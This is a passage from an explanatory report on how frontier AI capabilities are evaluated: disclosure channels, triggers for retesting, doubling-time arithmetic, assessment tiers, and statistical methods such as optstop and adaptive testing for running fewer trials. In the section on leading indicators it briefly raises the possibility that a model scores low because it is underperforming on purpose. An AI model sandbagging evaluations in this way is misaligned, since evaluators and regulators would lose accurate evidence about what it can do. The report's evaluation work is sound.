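Epoch AI could publish a sceptical review of the evidence on Mythos Preview without permission from a minister or a company, and METR could say that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold for automated research. This freedom is useful because a government tester that depends on a company for access to its next model might hesitate to publish either view.

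Private groups also have to negotiate for access. METR saw the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report because Anthropic agreed to share it. Byrne, the member of Parliament who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of one evaluator's published evidence. Epoch AI relies more on public models, so it depends less on developers but usually starts work after release.

Money can also tie evaluators to developers. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and credits. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's maths benchmark, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI was slow to disclose this and later apologised.

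### Is there anywhere to report a new ability?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a process for disclosing "dual-use" AI capabilities, meaning those that can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. The process is similar to the one for flaws in web browsers, where an outside researcher tells the browser's maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes.

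The proposed process has three roles. A finder, such as a developer or an outside tester, reports evidence of a new capability. A coordinator, acting as a clearinghouse for the US government, sorts the reports and passes on the important ones. Defenders, such as the agencies responsible for public health or critical infrastructure, analyse the capability and prepare for it. Some finders would report voluntarily, and the law could require reports from others.

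The comparison with software is imperfect because a model's ability may have no equivalent of the browser update that mostly ends the danger once users install it, especially if the weights are public. A warning is still useful if it gives defenders time. For example, if a model could suddenly help amateurs order dangerous DNA, the companies that make DNA could tighten their checks before other models gained the same ability.

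A coordinator would also hold a list of dangerous abilities that criminals and foreign spies would want. Companies might fear that their reports would leak to competitors or lead to new rules. And if reporting were easy, many reports would describe nothing new, so the coordinator would need experts to sort them. These are good reasons to limit who can read the reports and to ask finders for a transcript. The system for reporting software flaws has the same problems, but it works reasonably well.

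The US used to have part of such a channel. An October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Several narrower channels exist today. In July 2026 the White House launched an AI clearinghouse with private companies, but CNBC describes its purpose as addressing cyber vulnerabilities, so it may receive the flaws a model finds but no report on the model's other skills. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have explored how to adapt software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards, which would cover ways to get past a model's refusals. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This agreement is the closest match in subject, but the information goes to other member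 companies rather than to the public or its defenders.

Other channels are for reporting harm or broken rules. The AI Office accepts confidential reports about breaches of the AI Act. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. In Britain, organisations report cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre, and Burnham told the committee that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These reports are important, even if some of the rise comes from victims getting better at recognising AI, but they arrive after attackers have started to use the capability.

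No public channel in the UK, the US or the EU combines all three of the proposed roles for every kind of dangerous ability.

### Discoveries with no responsible recipient

| Discovery | Who is sure to hear about it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's tests show a jump in hacking ability before a European launch | The AI Office, through the developer's report | AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary sharing |
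| The same jump appears in a model that only the company's staff use | Perhaps California, in a summary | No outside body in the table at the start has a clear right to test the model |
| A hobbyist's scaffold gives an old model a dangerous skill | Nobody | The hobbyist has no duty to report it and no obvious place to do so |
| A published Chinese model is unexpectedly good at designing toxins | Nobody, unless a government team happens to test for it | Nobody can recall the weights |
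| A model becomes able to do most of an accountant's work | Nobody | The ability causes no catastrophe, so incident rules don't apply |
| A model can control unfamiliar laboratory robots | Nobody, until someone connects it to a listed risk | No institution has clear responsibility for the ability |

Suppose a university researcher discovers the ability with the laboratory robots. She could tell the developer, but two specialists there might each leave the finding to the other. AISI would probably understand it best and would probably read her email, but it has no duty to reply. CAISI deals mainly with companies, and the NSA's process covers hacking. The AI Office would want to know which rule the developer had broken, and the developer may not have broken any. If she knows a member of the scientific panel, she might persuade the panel to send an alert.

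Even if five organisations each had her email, the detection lag would continue because none of them is responsible. A government could fix part of this by naming one office to receive such reports and giving it a deadline for answering and a list of agencies to call. AISI and CAISI are the obvious candidates in their countries, but they would have to hire more people to read the reports or take some away from testing.

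## Which models are assessed, when, and how deeply?

A large developer can have many training runs in progress at once, and an outside evaluator has several developers to follow. Neither can test every model thoroughly, so both use easily gathered signals to decide which models to examine more closely. They also need rules for when to reassess a model, because its abilities can change after release.

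### What sets off an assessment?

Training compute is the easiest signal to use, because a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers exempt models trained with fewer than a certain number of computing operations from the assessment, unless they specialise in something risky such as biological sequences. These developers also consider whether they plan to release the model as a flagship product, whether new algorithms will get more out of the same compute, and which kinds of input the model will handle.

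During training, staff can watch leading indicators, which are cheap measurements that signal a possible jump in ability and the need for deeper testing. One of them is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Staff can measure perplexity on virology papers, for example, before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks. If it falls much further than it did in earlier models, the new model may have learned an unusual amount of virology. Benchmarks become useful later in training, unless the new model is likely to saturate them.

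Nobody can yet reliably infer a real-world ability from a gain on an indicator, so evaluators should look for departures from the usual pattern. They should also look into unexpectedly low scores, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

Watching many indicators causes false alarms. If each of 20 independent indicators has a 5% chance of reaching its alarm level by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real indicators tend to move together, which lowers this figure, but a team still needs a quick way to check an alarm, such as repeating the measurement on new questions.

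### Rules for testing again

The table compares two versions of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the EU's Code of Practice, which METR quotes in its comparison of safety policies.

| Document | Regular assessment | What else triggers one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | When "effective compute" has grown fourfold, or after six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | The Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement |
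| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months | Releasing a significantly more capable model, or finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before every external release of a frontier model | A much stronger agent, even if only staff use it; fine-tuning access, published weights or major new features; an update with an unexpected jump |
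| Google, April 2026 | Before the first external release of a new frontier model | A later version whose gains could undermine the argument that the risk is acceptable |
| EU Code of Practice | Before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests at points the developer defines; for a company's most capable models, an updated report at least every six months | Reasonable grounds to believe that the argument for accepting the risk no longer holds |

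In 2025 Anthropic had to run a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or a set period of work on elicitation, and ideally finish it within about a month. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing, so a fourfold increase means that a model performs as if the company had trained the old one with four times the compute. Anthropic used calendar time for elicitation because it had no way to measure how much prompts and scaffolds had improved its models.

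The time limit would usually have triggered a test before the compute threshold did. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so it takes about seven and a half months to quadruple. At double that pace (81-fold a year), it takes less than four months, so the compute threshold comes first. The rule would therefore have required more frequent tests if progress had accelerated.

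The current policy keeps a time limit, but Anthropic now decides for itself whether a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, instead of using a figure for effective compute. Outsiders could have asked for that figure, although its value was limited because Anthropic had described the measurement of effective compute as an open research question. If Anthropic concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from then to publish an analysis. Its trouble with the threshold for automated research suggests that it can reach such conclusions late.

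OpenAI assesses models in response to events and sets no maximum interval between assessments. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and says it will reassess its evaluations when better techniques appear. These triggers may change, because OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

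Google checks for a "material capability change" after a round of further training on a model. Staff look at the model's origin, size and benchmark scores, and may run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. This should catch many updates that don't come with a new name.

Other companies set fixed intervals. According to METR, Microsoft checks leading indicators at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

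Of the triggers for retesting, companies are most likely to miss a new scaffold from an outsider, because nothing happens inside the company when it appears. AISI lists the release of new agent frameworks as a reason to test a model again. Without such a rule, the best protection is retesting on a fixed schedule, which works even if nobody has noticed the scaffold.

### Does training compute still show which models matter?

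Several laws also use training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* argues that test-time compute has broken the link between training compute and ability. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

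Agents make the problem worse, because a single task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with long reasoning. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow for each call and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget.

The best reply is that test-time compute has diminishing returns. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared benchmark scores with the number of tokens used to reach them. Ruiloba Portilla did this work as a fellow at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international agreement based on compute thresholds. For models from every period studied, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given token budget.

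Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA's hardest questions, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts this difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but the token counts differ only about 14-fold. Both ratios fit an earlier estimate that training with a tenth of the compute requires 10 to 100 times as much test-time compute.

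A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, might match one trained with nine times the threshold if it used 14 to 25 times as many tokens. Making up for a hundredfold difference in training compute would take roughly 200 to 600 times as many tokens, and the smaller model's scores would probably level off first. Diminishing returns therefore keep a very small model from matching the frontier, but a model just below the threshold might still match one well above it.

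The exchange rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that talk to customers.

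These curves may level off earlier than curves for the tasks that safety testers care about. Many of the benchmarks used to draw them consist of short questions, whereas the models in AISI's hacking study were still improving at 50 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the number of tokens a model can usefully spend has grown over time on most benchmarks.

He takes another concern, which he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, more seriously. A developer can let a model reason at length, then use its best answers to train a better model of about the same size. The evidence that companies are doing this in a self-reinforcing loop is circumstantial, but falling token prices make such a loop more practical.

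Better algorithms are probably an even bigger problem for a fixed threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, then two years from now a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ today. High training compute is still a good reason to test a model, but it's worth taking a quick look at the benchmark scores of a model trained with less before deciding to skip it.

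### How quickly does a result go out of date?

If the ability of the best models doubles every d months, a result that is L months old understates it by a factor of

2^(L/d)

In February 2026, AISI estimated d for hacking at 4.7 months, measuring ability by the length of task a model can complete. Its earlier estimate, also shown in the table, was eight months.

| Age of the result | Factor if d = 4.7 | Factor if d = 8 |
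|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 5.9 | 2.8 |

A team can also choose the largest error it will accept, F, and solve for the age:

L = d × log₂ F

If the doubling time is 4.7 months, L can't exceed about 2.7 months if the factor is to stay below 1.5. Anthropic's current policy and the EU Code allow up to six months between regular reports, which is more than twice as long.

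The age runs from the day of the test, not the day of the report. If a team takes a month to analyse and publish each result, it has to start a new test every 1.7 months to stay within the limit. Anthropic's Risk Reports can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later. By then the information could be seven months old, which gives a factor of 2.8. (Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, which fills part of the gap.)

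The same formula can set a safety margin. Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Its framework gives no formula for these thresholds. Suppose the critical level is the ability to complete 16-hour hacking tasks and the next assessment is six months away. The alert threshold should then be 16 ÷ 2.4, or about 6.6 hours. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes the margin too small.

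This assumes steady growth, but progress comes in steps. A fixed model with the same tools and budget doesn't improve as its test result ages, but when a better model comes out, the old result can become badly outdated in a day. If a model arrives seven months ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did at exploiting software flaws, a one-month-old result is as outdated as an eight-month-old one would normally be, and the factor is 3.3 instead of 1.2. Regular scheduled tests are useful for tracking gradual improvements in scaffolding and elicitation, but a team also has to test whenever a much stronger model appears.

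### Three depths of assessment

Once something has triggered an assessment, the team has to decide how thorough it should be. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common types.

| Type | What it tests | Usual method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative assessment | Whether the new model is more capable than one the developer has already assessed | Mostly automated benchmarks | Days |
| Bottleneck assessment | Whether the model supplies a skill whose absence now stops people from causing severe harm | Harder tests, probing by experts and sometimes trials with volunteers | A few days to two weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up |
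| Threat simulation | How much the model helps with a realistic version of a whole attack | For biology, novices attempt a safe imitation of the main steps, with and without the model | No typical figure |

Threat simulations provide the most direct evidence, but they are too expensive to run on every model. The Forum suggests running them periodically to learn what a certain level of ability means in practice, then applying the findings to other models at that level. The simulations can also show what score on a cheaper bottleneck test should cause concern.

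Suppose a company's last fully assessed model scored 40% on a set of questions about failed virology experiments, and experts average 60%. If the new model scores 42%, it is still far below expert level, and the company can probably stop there. If it scores 55%, it could already be at expert level if the measurement is slightly off, so the company moves on to a bottleneck assessment.

Experts then list the skills that a novice would need but lack. If novices with the model's help still do much worse than experts on one essential skill, that skill remains a bottleneck, and the company can treat the risk as low. If they reach expert level on all the listed skills, the company can add safeguards immediately or run a threat simulation to find out how much the model helps.

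Even a simulation may be inconclusive. If 8 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 3 of 40 without it, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance. Repeating the study with many more people is hard because volunteers and laboratories are expensive.

Companies don't always follow this order. A model that can operate a computer or interpret laboratory photos may deserve a deeper assessment even if its benchmark scores are ordinary. The Forum also notes that testing models one at a time can miss what they can do together, for example if one is good at planning an attack and another at carrying it out.

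A company can also act before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it couldn't rule that out.

The weak point of any such sequence is the initial screening test. If it flags 90% of the models that matter, and the deeper test detects 95% of those, the two tests catch 85.5%. Improving the deeper test to 100% would raise this only to 90%. The Forum therefore recommends flagging too many models rather than too few, since a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary test.

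### How AISI chooses

In its first year, AISI focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. It used training compute as one way to identify them, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. When it published this account in October 2024, it wanted to move towards testing a model at several points in its life, such as when it sets a new record or gains a new tool.

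AISI chose which risks to test based on how much harm they could cause, whether government expertise would help, and whether someone else was already testing them. The last criterion matters a lot for a small team, because a second good test of the same ability is less likely to change anyone's decision.

AISI's tests came in three tiers:

1. Light tests are automated and cover many areas. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
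2. Standard tests add elicitation tailored to the model, some work by experts and a close reading of individual successes and failures. They take one to two weeks and follow a relevant rise in ability in the light tests.
3. Elevated tests involve full-scale probing by experts and sometimes studies with volunteers. They take several weeks and follow a large jump or a worrying result.

AISI called these tiers its "ideal end state", so it may not have followed them in every case. It also listed as an open question how well light tests predict the results of deeper ones. If light tests often miss what deeper tests would find, AISI would save time but miss the models it most needs to catch.

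### What an assessment costs

Newer examples suggest that these durations are still realistic for short tests, but individual runs have become longer. GPT-6 Astra typically took almost two days to complete AISI's Zero Energy range. Testers can run several attempts at once if they have enough computers, so ten attempts needn't take ten times as long as one. They still have to wait for the slowest attempt and then analyse the results.

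Most published cost figures cover only computing. Astra's 11 completed runs cost very roughly $4,700 in total, based on their median cost. If three people worked full time for the five months it took to build the range, at $15,000 a month each (the staffing and pay are invented), their work would have cost $225,000, almost 50 times as much as the runs. A team can therefore save far more by reusing a good test than by cutting a few attempts, at least until models saturate it.

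Computing costs for a given level of performance are also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, falls by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very uncertain, since a weighted average that excludes one outlying group gives a factor of 27. At these rates, a score that cost $10,000 to reach this year might cost between $140 and $370 next year.

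Falling prices can make a finding such as "only a wealthy attacker could afford this" outdated within a year. None of the policies in the table uses a fall in price as a trigger, so a team would have to add that one itself. The newest models don't become cheaper to test as prices fall, because testers give them longer tasks and larger budgets.

### Choosing under a budget

A team that can't afford every assessment can rank them by expected value:

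priority = (chance that the test changes a decision × harm avoided if it does) ÷ cost

The three assessments below are invented, as are all their numbers. Harm is in dollars so that it can be compared with cost.

| Assessment | Chance of changing a decision | Harm avoided if it does | Cost | Harm avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests on a new flagship model | 20% | $50 million | $100,000 | $100 |
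| Biology bottleneck assessment of the same model | 3% | $2 billion | $300,000 | $200 |
| Retest of an older model with a popular new scaffold | 5% | $10 million | $20,000 | $25 |

The biology assessment comes first, although it costs the most and is the least likely to change anything. With $400,000, the team could run that assessment and the hacking tests but not the retest.

The first number in the formula is different from the chance that the model is dangerous. If a company will add strict biology safeguards whatever the result, even a test that confirms the danger has zero value under this rule, because it doesn't change the decision. The test might still be useful for other reasons, such as showing which safeguards to build. A test also has little value if nobody who can delay a release will read the result in time.

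The ranking is fragile because some of the inputs are guesses. If the biology assessment has a 0.3% chance of changing a decision instead of 3%, it avoids only $20 of harm per dollar and drops from first place to last. Hardly anyone has enough experience with such assessments to tell those two probabilities apart. The team should try a few plausible values and see whether the order changes before relying on the ranking.

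The rule works worst for unfamiliar risks. Nobody can estimate the harm avoided by testing for an ability that nobody has thought of, so it is missing from the table and in practice has a priority of zero. For example, the ability to control unfamiliar laboratory robots would be missing until someone noticed it. The rule also leaves out the benefit to later assessments. An open-ended search that finds a new ability can lead to a test that the team then uses on every later model.

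Anthropic's 2025 policy required a compelling case that the company wasn't overlooking any substantial threat. The requirement was sensible, but a team can't list threats it hasn't thought of, and people who have just spent months on a list are likely to think it's complete.

A simpler remedy is to set aside part of the budget for open-ended search before ranking anything else. Suppose the team has $420,000, enough for all three assessments. Skipping the retest would free $20,000, enough to cover the direct costs of 20 experiments like the one with Apple's App Store, or more than 40 automated searches at $450 each, though not the experts' time to study the results.

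The retest would have avoided $500,000 of harm on average (5% of $10 million). To match that, the search would need, for example, a 1% chance of leading to a discovery that avoids $50 million of harm. Nobody knows whether 1% is realistic. If the team records what each search finds and what happens as a result, after a few years it will have some basis for deciding whether to reserve 5% or 20% of its budget for searches.

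## How can testers learn as much from fewer runs?

A team can also get more from its budget by running each test fewer times. Testers usually decide in advance how many times a model will attempt each task, then run every trial regardless of the early results. With 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, that makes 2,000 trials, many of which add almost no information.

### What an extra run is worth

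If a model succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its measured success rate after n independent runs is:

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n ]

Each extra run reduces the error by less than the one before, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. The number of runs needed also depends on p, the model's success rate on the task. A standard error of 5 points takes 100 runs if the model succeeds half the time, but only 36 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A team that runs every task 36 times will measure the easy tasks more precisely than it needs to and the uncertain ones not precisely enough.

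In an extreme case, a model always solves 100 of the 200 tasks and never solves the other 100. One run of each task gives the correct score of 50%, and the remaining 1,800 trials only repeat it. But the testers can't know beforehand that the model will be this consistent, so they need a rule for deciding whether to run more trials as the results come in.

### How optstop decides when to stop

AISI's free software package optstop applies such a rule. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works:

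1. The tester divides the evaluation into groups, such as one model on one benchmark, and sets the precision each group needs. Tasks should run in random order so that the early results don't all come from easy ones.
2. After each repeated run of a task, optstop updates a "credible interval", a range that should contain the model's true success rate on that task with a stated probability (97% by default). Once the interval is narrow enough, optstop skips the remaining repeats.
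3. Every so often, it combines the results from all the tasks into an estimate for the whole group.
4. If the group's interval is narrower than the target, optstop ends the group, including any tasks the model hasn't tried yet. A target of 5 points means the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 points either way. This is the precision rule.
5. If the interval is still too wide but has stopped shrinking, optstop ends the group anyway. To check this stabilisation rule, it fits a straight line to the most recent widths and looks for a slope close to zero.
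6. If neither rule applies, the group runs to its full planned length.

The third step uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats the tasks as different but related. For pass-or-fail scores, it assumes that the success rate on task i is

θᵢ = σ(μ + τzᵢ)

σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's capability index, μ is the model's level on a typical task, τ is how much the tasks differ, and zᵢ is task i's individual deviation. The group's score is the average of the θᵢ. If a model fails a task twice but usually succeeds on the others, the estimate for that task stays well above zero. After ten failures, it is much lower. The method can therefore combine tasks that have had very different numbers of runs.

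Tracking individual tasks can save many runs. If all trials were interchangeable coin flips, getting a 5-point interval around a 50% score would take about 1,880 trials. In Pilditch's test at that level, optstop needed 815, presumably because repeated runs of the same task tended to give the same result.

### What the validation showed

Pilditch tried three kinds of scoring at three levels of performance, with about 200 tasks run ten times each. The software ran in "shadow mode", which completes every trial but records where it would have stopped, so he could compare the shortened result with the full one.

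| Scoring | Benchmarks and models | Trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | MATH with GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPQA Diamond and MMLU with GPT-4o | 59–84% |
| Whole-number rating from 0 to 10 | WritingBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57–92% |
| Continuous score | WritingBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93–97% |

Across the nine settings, optstop would have used between 54 and 857 of the roughly 2,000 planned trials. Stopping early changed the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. In the pass-or-fail and continuous settings, ordinary random samples of the same size were about as accurate. The main benefit of optstop is therefore that it shows testers when they have enough data, which they couldn't have known in advance.

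The savings depend on the design of the test and the order of the tasks. In a smaller experiment with 100 tasks and five runs each, optstop saved about half of the pass-or-fail trials. When Pilditch replayed the rating results in shuffled orders, the savings rose to about 96%.

The intervals may also be too narrow. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A likely reason is that they don't account for how much the results depend on which tasks the model happened to attempt.

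Every task stays eligible, which AISI presents as an advantage over methods that shrink the test beforehand, but a run can still end before every task has been tried. The shortest run ended after 54 trials on 54 different tasks, so the other 146 would have gone untried. Skipping them hardly affects an average score, but one of them might have been the only task to reveal a new skill.

### Do the savings carry over to long agent tasks?

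The validation used public benchmarks with questions that a model can answer in a single response. Agent tasks can be far longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that agents used an average of 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes per run on its 46 command-line tasks. Running every task ten times would take about 4.5 billion tokens for each model.

That is expensive, but it is only 460 trials. Even if repeated runs agreed as often as they did on GPQA Diamond, a 50% score would have an interval almost 7 points wide after all 460, so the precision rule would save no trials with a 5-point target. A team could accept a looser target, which is often good enough for a first look. In another of Pilditch's tests, a 20-point target needed 117 of 1,500 trials, compared with 608 for a 5-point target.

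Stopping early can also slow testing down, because testers have to see the first results before deciding whether to continue. GPT-6 Astra would take about 18 days to make ten attempts at AISI's Zero Energy range one after another, but perhaps only two or three days if the attempts ran at the same time. A team with a few weeks of access before a release may well prefer to pay for the extra runs.

AISI says that leaner tests save fewer trials, but that cutting even a few can be worthwhile when each is expensive. Partial credit, which Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench awards, could also help, because continuous scores produced the largest savings. However, a precise average of partial credit doesn't show whether the model ever finishes a task, which is usually what matters for a cyberattack.

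### Choosing the most informative tasks

Instead of cutting repeats, testers can skip tasks whose result they can already guess. Adaptive testing, which comes from school and university exams, gives each task a difficulty and chooses the next task to suit the model's estimated ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) sets out the usual measure of what a task contributes. In its simplest form it is:

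information = p(1 − p)

A task's information is 0.25 when the model's predicted chance of success is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so one task at 50% gives about as much information as 25 tasks at 99%.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested adaptive question selection on an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's developers kept changing it and rerunning a 519-question benchmark, which took about three hours each time. The study used 287 earlier runs to learn how difficult the questions were, then estimated the scores of 287 later runs from a subset of the questions. With 200 questions, the best adaptive method's estimates differed from the full-benchmark scores by 1.03 points on average, compared with 1.79 for random selection. Random selection would have needed about 330 questions to match that accuracy.

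A simpler adaptive method, which gives the agent a single ability score, did worse than random selection with 75 questions or fewer. With 50 questions, its average error was 6.5 points, compared with 4.4 for random selection. For everyday use, the team chose a fixed set of questions spread evenly across difficulty levels. Its average error with 200 questions was 1.40 points, but the questions can all run at once, and developers can compare results on the same questions across versions.

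All of this needs a bank of tasks with known difficulty, and building one takes results from many models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a system that picks tasks close to a model's ability and was calibrated on 102 models. The system in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used more than 3,000. A new, secret test of a dangerous skill has no such results to draw on. She and Lin also advise recalibrating after any material change to an agent's model, prompts or tools, and a new frontier model is a material change.

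Testing only on tasks of medium difficulty suits routine comparisons much better than scanning for new capabilities. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of past attempts solved. When scaffolds changed or newer models arrived, this smaller set preserved the agents' ranking better than their exact scores. It could save substantial money, since one evaluation of agents on nine benchmarks cost roughly $40,000. But it excludes every task that no model has solved yet, which is where a new ability would first show up.

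### Looking at the results as they arrive

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) run a benchmark in batches and check after each batch whether they can answer their question. This method, called sequential testing, needs no record of past models.

Checking repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose two models are equally good, and a tester accepts a 5% risk of wrongly declaring one better. If the tester checks five times and stops at the first significant difference, the risk rises to about 14%. Arviv and colleagues use a correction from medical trials that sets a stricter threshold for every check. With five checks, the gap between the models has to be about 2.4 standard errors instead of 2.

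In a trial on the stored answers of 206 models that handle both images and text, the method needed 20% of the examples to estimate a model's score to within 2.5 points. Comparing two models more than 2 points apart usually took at most 40% of the benchmark. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of it, and even then the test often couldn't tell which model was better.

One of Arviv and colleagues' stopping rules is particularly useful for capability thresholds. A company may only need to know whether a model is above or below a certain score, so it can stop testing once the answer is clear. In one experiment, they discarded models that were clearly below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. This used 30% of the examples, compared with 50% when they measured every model with the same precision.

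The guarantees assume independent examples, and running the examples in a different order can change when testing stops. Arviv and colleagues also didn't correct for comparing many pairs of models, so a long ranking would contain more errors than the stated risk suggests.

### Using cheap and expensive graders together

Sometimes testers can afford the runs but not the grading, for instance when experts have to read long transcripts. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a cheap grader marks every answer and an expensive one marks a sample. Comparing their marks on the sample gives an estimate of the cheap grader's average error, which is then used to correct its overall result. If the cheap grader passes 70% of all answers but its pass rate on the sample is 8 points too high, the corrected estimate is 62%.

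The best share of answers to send to the expensive grader is:

share = √[ (c/C) × E/(V − E) ]

Here c and C are the costs of the cheap and expensive grades, E is the cheap grader's average squared error, and V is the variance of the expensive grades. Suppose experts cost 100 times as much as the cheap grader and would pass half the answers, so V is 0.25. If the cheap grader is wrong 10% of the time, E is 0.1 and the experts should grade about 8% of the answers. The evaluation then costs about half as much as an equally precise one graded only by experts. But if the cheap grader is wrong 25% of the time, it is useless, and the experts should do all the grading.

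Testers can save more by having the expensive grader check more of the answers that the cheap grader is least sure about. To keep the estimate unbiased, a checked answer that had a one-in-five chance of selection gets five times the weight in the correction. When Angelopoulos and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 this way, they needed about 40% of the usual budget for a typical error of 5 points. But their expensive grader was another AI model, so this result doesn't show how well the method works with human experts.

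If the answers are all about equally hard to grade, choosing them carefully is no better than picking them at random. A new kind of task also starts without any data on the cheap grader's mistakes, so in some of the experiments the expensive grader had to mark the first 200 examples. This is a serious limitation for new abilities, because automatic graders can be least reliable on the hardest tasks, as Lu and colleagues found.

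### When one success is enough

A precise average can still miss a rare success. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a task, n independent runs will all fail with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 runs and 5% for 300.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate that would fail this often at least 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, suggests skipping the remaining runs of a task after consistently correct or incorrect answers. Stopping after correct answers is usually harmless, but stopping after incorrect ones can hide an ability, though the software logs every run it skips.

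This matters most for an ability that is just appearing, since a model may succeed only rarely at first. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, a model that got 80% of the steps right finished only 1% of the time. A single success in 300 runs might be the only warning before the next model makes the ability practical. Someone who can recognise a success could already use the ability by trying repeatedly. At a 1% success rate and an invented cost of $10 per attempt, 300 attempts would cost $3,000 and give a 95% chance of at least one success. For an established ability, missing a few successes would change the score only slightly.

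The safeguard in optstop is meant for these cases. When estimated success falls below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target effectively becomes a 1-point target. None of the nine validation settings triggered the safeguard, but Pilditch also tested it on artificial data in which 0.65% of runs succeeded. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated a success rate of 2.7%, while with it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

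For that test, however, he had set the safeguard to switch on below 10% rather than the default of 1%. The early estimate was 2.7%, so at the default setting the safeguard might not have switched on in time.

A safeguard for the group's average also can't protect individual tasks. Suppose a model has gained a 1% chance of success on each of five tasks out of the 200, with no change on the others. Its average score rises by 0.025 percentage points, which is too small to detect with any reasonable precision target. Even under the full plan, those five tasks get only 50 runs in total, and there is a 61% chance that all 50 fail.

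The savings could help here if the team runs the saved trials on the hardest tasks. In the validation, optstop saved an average of about 1,600 of the 2,000 trials, enough for 300 runs on each of five tasks. The team would have to guess which five, perhaps favoring tasks where the model made partial progress or where success would be most dangerous.

Testers can afford 300 runs of a short question but seldom of a long project. For experiments too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, Kapoor and colleagues recommend looking for the best an agent can do with enough resources to get past incidental failures. Better elicitation can replace many repeated runs. If a better scaffold raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, testers need 29 runs instead of 299 for a 95% chance of seeing a success.

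### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

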